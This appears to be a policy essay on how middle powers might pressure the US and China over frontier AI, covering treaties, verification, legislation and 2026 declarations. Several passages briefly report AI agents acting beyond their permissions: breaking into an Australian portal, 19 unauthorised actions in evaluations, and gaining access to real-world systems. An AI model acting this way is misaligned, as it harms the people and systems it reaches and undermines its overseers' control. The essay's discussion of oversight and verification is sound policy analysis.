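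Some countries that could put pressure on Washington have chosen to cooperate with it instead. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists Japan, India and Finland as members and describes joining as good for Norway's security. A government that joined for that reason is unlikely to threaten the US chip supply.

Threatening to withhold market access works better for modest demands than for large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 30 from the coalition's markets. It will comply with a safety test that costs it 10, but it will leave those markets if told to abandon a model worth 200. A coalition with a large market can therefore get documents, tests and incident reports, but probably not a halt to development.

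The other sources of leverage are weaker. Gulf governments could close the data centres in their countries, but American companies have most of their computing power at home. Democracies cannot forbid researchers to emigrate, so they would have to offer comparable work to keep them. A boycott would hurt a developer only if many private customers joined, and it would deprive hospitals and companies of tools they already use.

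A superpower can also cut off its customers before they stop buying. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Afterwards, *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) described "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI", who urged their governments to act. The episode could leave a government wanting more leverage over Washington but more afraid to use what it has.

### A treaty without the superpowers

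The researchers who coined the term "Vassal's Wager" have proposed that middle powers avoid it by forming a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, initially without either superpower. Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the proposal to the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI.

Under the middle-power proposal, members would stop the most dangerous AI research and accept a verification system. The proposal borrows that system from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That draft would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. It is built around a coalition led by the United States and China, whereas the middle-power proposal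 addresses how to bring the superpowers in when neither wants to join.

The proposed treaty would put mostly economic pressure on outsiders. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to them and restrict imports of their AI services. The proposal cites precedents in the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would tighten these controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance which research triggers each step, and all members would act at once so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation.

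The last resort is force. The researchers would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence. MIRI's *Summary* also accepts narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. A coalition led by the United States and China might credibly threaten a smaller country with such operations. It is very hard to believe that Canada and the Netherlands would attack a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

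The obligations would apply only once the members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so early signatories would not have to confront a superpower while the group was still weak. The researchers expect the coalition to attract members as it grows, because outsiders would lose more and more trade. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

The plan assumes that whoever first automates all AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, so middle powers lose their independence even if the winner avoids a catastrophe. It also assumes that middle powers' governments come to believe this early enough to act. The researchers concede that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may tolerate even complete isolation for a while.

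In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said after talks with AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If he is right, then by the proposal's reasoning a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late.

### Who would sign?

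The activation threshold addresses one part of the free-riding problem well. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreement needs 20 equal states to activate it. Once active, it has a 60% chance of preventing a disaster in which each state would lose 100. Each member loses 15 (5 from lost trade and 10 from retaliation).

The first 19 states lose nothing by signing, because the agreement is not yet active. The twentieth gains 60 and loses 15, so it should sign too. It would sign as long as it thought the agreement had more than a 15% chance of working.

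A twenty-first state has less reason to join. If it would raise the chance of success by only three percentage points, it gains 3 and loses 15 by joining. If trade restrictions would make it lose 14 by staying outside, joining leaves it 2 better off. But a superpower could then keep it out by offering chips or tariff cuts worth slightly more than 2. To break up a coalition of exactly 20, the superpower would have to offer one member more than 45.

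Real states would also lose very different amounts from retaliation. For a country like Estonia, retaliation might mean losing American military support, a loss of 80 instead of 10. Estonia would then lose 25 overall by signing, even if its signature activated the whole agreement. Joint retaliation would not fix this, because Canadian tariffs would not replace American troops in the Baltic.

The population threshold could be harder to reach than the economic one. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September declaration that Norway and Finland led, is the closest thing to a list of interested governments. By recent national figures, the 20 countries on its first list have roughly 15% of the world's economic output but only about 6% of its people. The European Commission also signed, and counting the whole EU raises those shares to about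 25% and 9%. To reach 20% of the world's population without China or the United States, the coalition would need either India or all four of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Signing a call for common standards is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to embargo the United States.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access. A coalition of middle powers would control only some of these, because American companies design the leading chips and own most of the large cloud services.

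How much pressure the coalition needs depends on why the superpowers are racing. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too. Katzke and Futerman reason that a government worried enough about superintelligence to race for it should also worry that the race could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control over the AI, or undermine liberal democracy.

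If they are right, a coalition could achieve more by helping each superpower verify what the other is doing than by punishing both. If American leaders think they can win safely, verification alone will not persuade them to accept limits, and economic pressure may not either.

### Leicht's objections

Leicht, who writes on AI strategy, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that these attempts have not worked and that they use up attention and goodwill these countries need for other things.

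Leicht's main example of failure is the EU's AI Act. European governments have repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and the technology changes faster than the European Commission can respond. Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice is well made. But he expects that if any duty becomes a serious burden, the developer will ask the US government for help, and Europe will back down. He doubts that the transparency Europe has gained goes far enough beyond what California already requires to justify the effort.

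Leicht thinks international efforts have done worse. The UN has no power when a great power objects, and he sees no way that an American government would let other countries decide its AI policy. Campaigners reply that agreed red lines will be useful once politicians start to care. Leicht thinks they still need to explain how this would happen.

He praises the middle-power treaty proposal for correctly identifying how much force would be necessary, and thinks it therefore shows why nobody will carry it out. The strategy has no way to back out halfway, rewards any member that defects, and requires politically very different countries to threaten an ally.

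Leicht also expects outside pressure to become less effective over time. Europe's data protection law spread abroad partly because officials settled it before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition formed. Presidents and voters now pay attention to AI, and the US government watches for foreign rules that affect American companies.

Leicht says the strategy harms American safety advocates, who now have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation. Announcing a plan to constrain the United States from abroad also makes even mild treaties harder to agree on. Within middle powers, advocates lose credibility when they ask a government to use its scarce leverage on a global problem, or when they hesitate to support local data centres for fear of adding another competitor to the race. These advocates also have limited money and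 few trained people.

Leicht thinks middle powers should work on access and resilience. Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich, poorly prepared countries first, so the governments of those countries should pay for defensive technology. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power cannot tax those profits as Washington can, and it needs an economic plan before that happens. Leicht also considers cornered countries dangerous. He accepts that those in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", and that a desperate government might use it even though doing so would be economic suicide. He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could one day influence AI development again, if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

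### How good are the replies?

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration with six middle powers, promising outside testing and shutdown mechanisms. These are only promises, and the companies may have signed because the commitments required little of them. Still, foreign governments obtained them in the kind of public, high-level setting where Leicht thought such efforts would now fail.

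There is also a technical dispute about whether European rules can spread. One argument is that a company can satisfy Europe with extra documents. Schwab and colleagues cite the opposing view that most safety measures in the European code apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that follow the code in Europe would follow it everywhere. This holds only while they stay in the European market and the Commission enforces the rules, which Leicht doubts.

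The choice between global rules and national interests is less sharp than Leicht suggests. Requiring developers to report break-ins by their agents within two days would make Australia safer, and everyone else too. A national institute that can test models helps its government decide what to buy, defend its hospitals and argue for international standards. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services, which is much of what Leicht recommends, while its prime minister was promoting an international compact. But for an embargo on the United States, the trade-off is as severe as Leicht says.

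Supporters of the treaty also reply that resilience does not help against a superintelligence that nobody can control. If they are right about the danger, Leicht's alternative would protect people from the smaller harms but not from the largest one. Even so, the size of the danger does not make an unlikely plan more likely to work, and his critics would still have to show that a coalition could form and hold. Judging by the arithmetic above, the states that depend most on Washington would probably stay out.

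Brookings and Chatham House propose something in between, with middle powers preserving their choice of suppliers and coordinating where they can, for example by pooling expert staff or negotiating purchases together. These measures don't limit what OpenAI may build, but they make it more believable that a buyer would refuse its products, since a hospital system that can switch to another model within a month has something to bargain with. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Chatham House thinks serious global coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where existing institutions can take it on. The September declaration gives this view some support by citing recent cases of AI systems gaining access to real-world systems without permission.

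### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

A coalition would need members that can carry out a common rule at home. Schwab and colleagues tested this indirectly by reading the laws, guidance, strategies and draft rules of 20 middle-power jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Earlier surveys mostly counted laws, but they split each text into provisions and recorded who owes what to whom, and with what legal force. They also recorded the absence of a duty as a finding when they had confirmed it.

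The study covers four kinds of rule, spanning a model's development through to any harm it causes: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions on certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 have at least one provision in three or more of these areas, and 11 have at least one in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area.

Most of the rules would be hard to combine into a common limit on frontier models. Three-quarters of the binding texts apply to general-purpose AI without defining it, and most existing definitions are in guidance and strategies. If ten of these countries agreed to ban training above some level of capability, most would first have to write into law what they were banning.

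Their prohibitions also apply too late for this purpose. They address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait until someone causes harm. A treaty against superintelligence would have to stop a capability before anyone used it. Four-fifths of the responsible bodies also received their mandates before general-purpose AI was regulated. A banking supervisor can require a bank to report a failed AI system but has no authority over the company that trained it.

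Schwab and colleagues conclude that these countries agree on the form of regulation but differ on its force. They think governments could close many gaps domestically, starting with duties to report incidents, before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Closing these gaps would be worthwhile even if no coalition formed.

The study understates one kind of capacity because its four areas exclude export licensing, which the Netherlands could use to stop a shipment of machines next week. A state can have almost no AI law and still have very strong leverage. The study is also a working paper about legal texts and has little information on how well officials enforce them. It does show that few middle powers could yet verify or enforce a limit on model development, even among themselves. They would have trouble demanding that the superpowers accept a verification and enforcement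 system they had not built at home.

### What neutral states could check

Schwab and colleagues suggest that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but can realistically build the machinery that such treaties need.

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying but would not want the other's inspectors near its best models. A country with no frontier developer has less use for stolen secrets, so it could supply inspectors, examine chips for tampering, or host the laboratory that analyses the evidence.

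In one possible arrangement, the interception devices that Baker and colleagues describe would keep sealed samples of what a data centre had computed. A neutral laboratory would rerun some of them and tell the other side only whether the results matched what the operator had declared. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a secret training run leaves 300 separate traces and the laboratory checks 1% of all samples at random. The chance of missing every trace is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Checking 1% could therefore be enough, provided that the devices recorded everything and the operator had not hidden a second data centre.

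Dealing with hidden sites would require inspectors and interviews, and people from a neutral state might help most there. An engineer in Shenzhen or San Francisco who wanted to report a violation might trust an office in Singapore or Vienna more than a rival power's embassy.

Few of the countries likely to supply inspectors are fully neutral. Finland belongs to NATO, and Singapore's defence ties to the United States might keep its inspectors out of China's most secret data centres. A mixed team that included people from countries such as Brazil, Kenya or Kazakhstan might be acceptable to both the United States and China. Governments could start training inspectors now, since the Cold War work on detecting nuclear tests was not put to use for decades.

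All of this requires the superpowers' consent, except that a state can inspect data centres on its own territory. If Norway, Finland and the Emirates recorded large training runs in the same way and let one another check the records, they would have a working example to offer and would make it harder to hide a run abroad. American developers might respond by building elsewhere, so it would be safest for several hosts to adopt the rule at the same time.

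### September's call and the Paris Call

Governments launched several initiatives on frontier AI in autumn 2026. None uses any of the levers described above.

| Initiative | Supporters | What it asks for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Mandatory testing before release; shared incident reports; exploring a new international institution | None |
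| Paris Call, November | Six states and ten companies at first; later nine states | Common evaluation methods; shutdown mechanisms; alerts about serious incidents | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November | His own proposal | A global framework with independent oversight | One year |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Britain | Human control; openness about risks; independent checks; beneficial use | During Britain's 2027 G20 presidency |

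Four of the seven states in the main comparison signed the September call: Finland, Estonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not among the first signatories. Estonia signed although it had not endorsed the A Coruña declaration on military AI. Neither text had American support, but the September call would restrict American and Chinese companies, not Estonia's army.

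The call asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability levels. It does not say that the institution's decisions would be binding. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the call in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

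Campaigners wanted more than the existing text. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, Brakel (2026) argued in *We must pressure AI companies* that governments should push companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Even the existing text is fairly demanding for the Emirates, because it hosts American developers and has now endorsed mandatory testing. It could require that testing in its own contracts without waiting for the UN.

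The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first state signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Finland is the only one of the seven main cases on either list. The Emirates signed a separate declaration in Paris on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

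The companies made the most specific promises. Developers of frontier models said they would disclose known risks and set up ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the agent that broke into the Australian portal was running on an internal model. The developers also agreed to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

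The Paris Call leaves enforcement to national authorities, and its signatories commit to strict compliance with the safety standards those authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important authority is the American government, which did not sign, although its treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it too weak.

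Even the wording on verification differed between versions. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The addition is welcome, but no version specifies who would verify what.

### The Manchester Compact and the UN's year

Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By late November, Burnham wanted to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. Its four principles are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts can check developers' work; and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

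Britain can offer technical expertise as well as a venue. Its AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs, a count that Schwab and colleagues cite. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers might therefore not yet be able to comply with a compact that required them to show their models were safe.

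The G20's main attraction is that it includes the United States, China and India, which were all missing from the Paris Call. Their membership is also the main problem, because the group works by consensus and either superpower could weaken the text, as Russia and the United States did in Geneva. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to coordinate financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That crisis was already threatening the economies of all Brown's counterparts, whereas governments still disagree about how serious the danger from AI is.

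Britain has described itself as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, September 2026). It may be better placed than most to persuade American companies, several of which have large offices in London, but China has less reason to see a close American ally as neutral. Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain will be asking others to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home. Legislation on incident reporting would give its proposal more weight and be useful even if the compact failed.

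UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a shorter deadline on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can convene governments and embarrass them, but he cannot make them negotiate. The September call gives him a group of countries that have already agreed to explore an institution, and the British presidency will cover most of the same year.

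Middle powers could agree within a year on a common form for reporting incidents, or on having several national institutes test the same models and publish the results. Both would help the countries that signed, whatever the United States and China did. A treaty with inspections in American and Chinese data centres would take much longer, and those two governments would currently lose little more than goodwill by refusing it. To change that, middle powers would have to make access to their chips, markets or sites conditional on the two governments joining, and accept the retaliation that followed.
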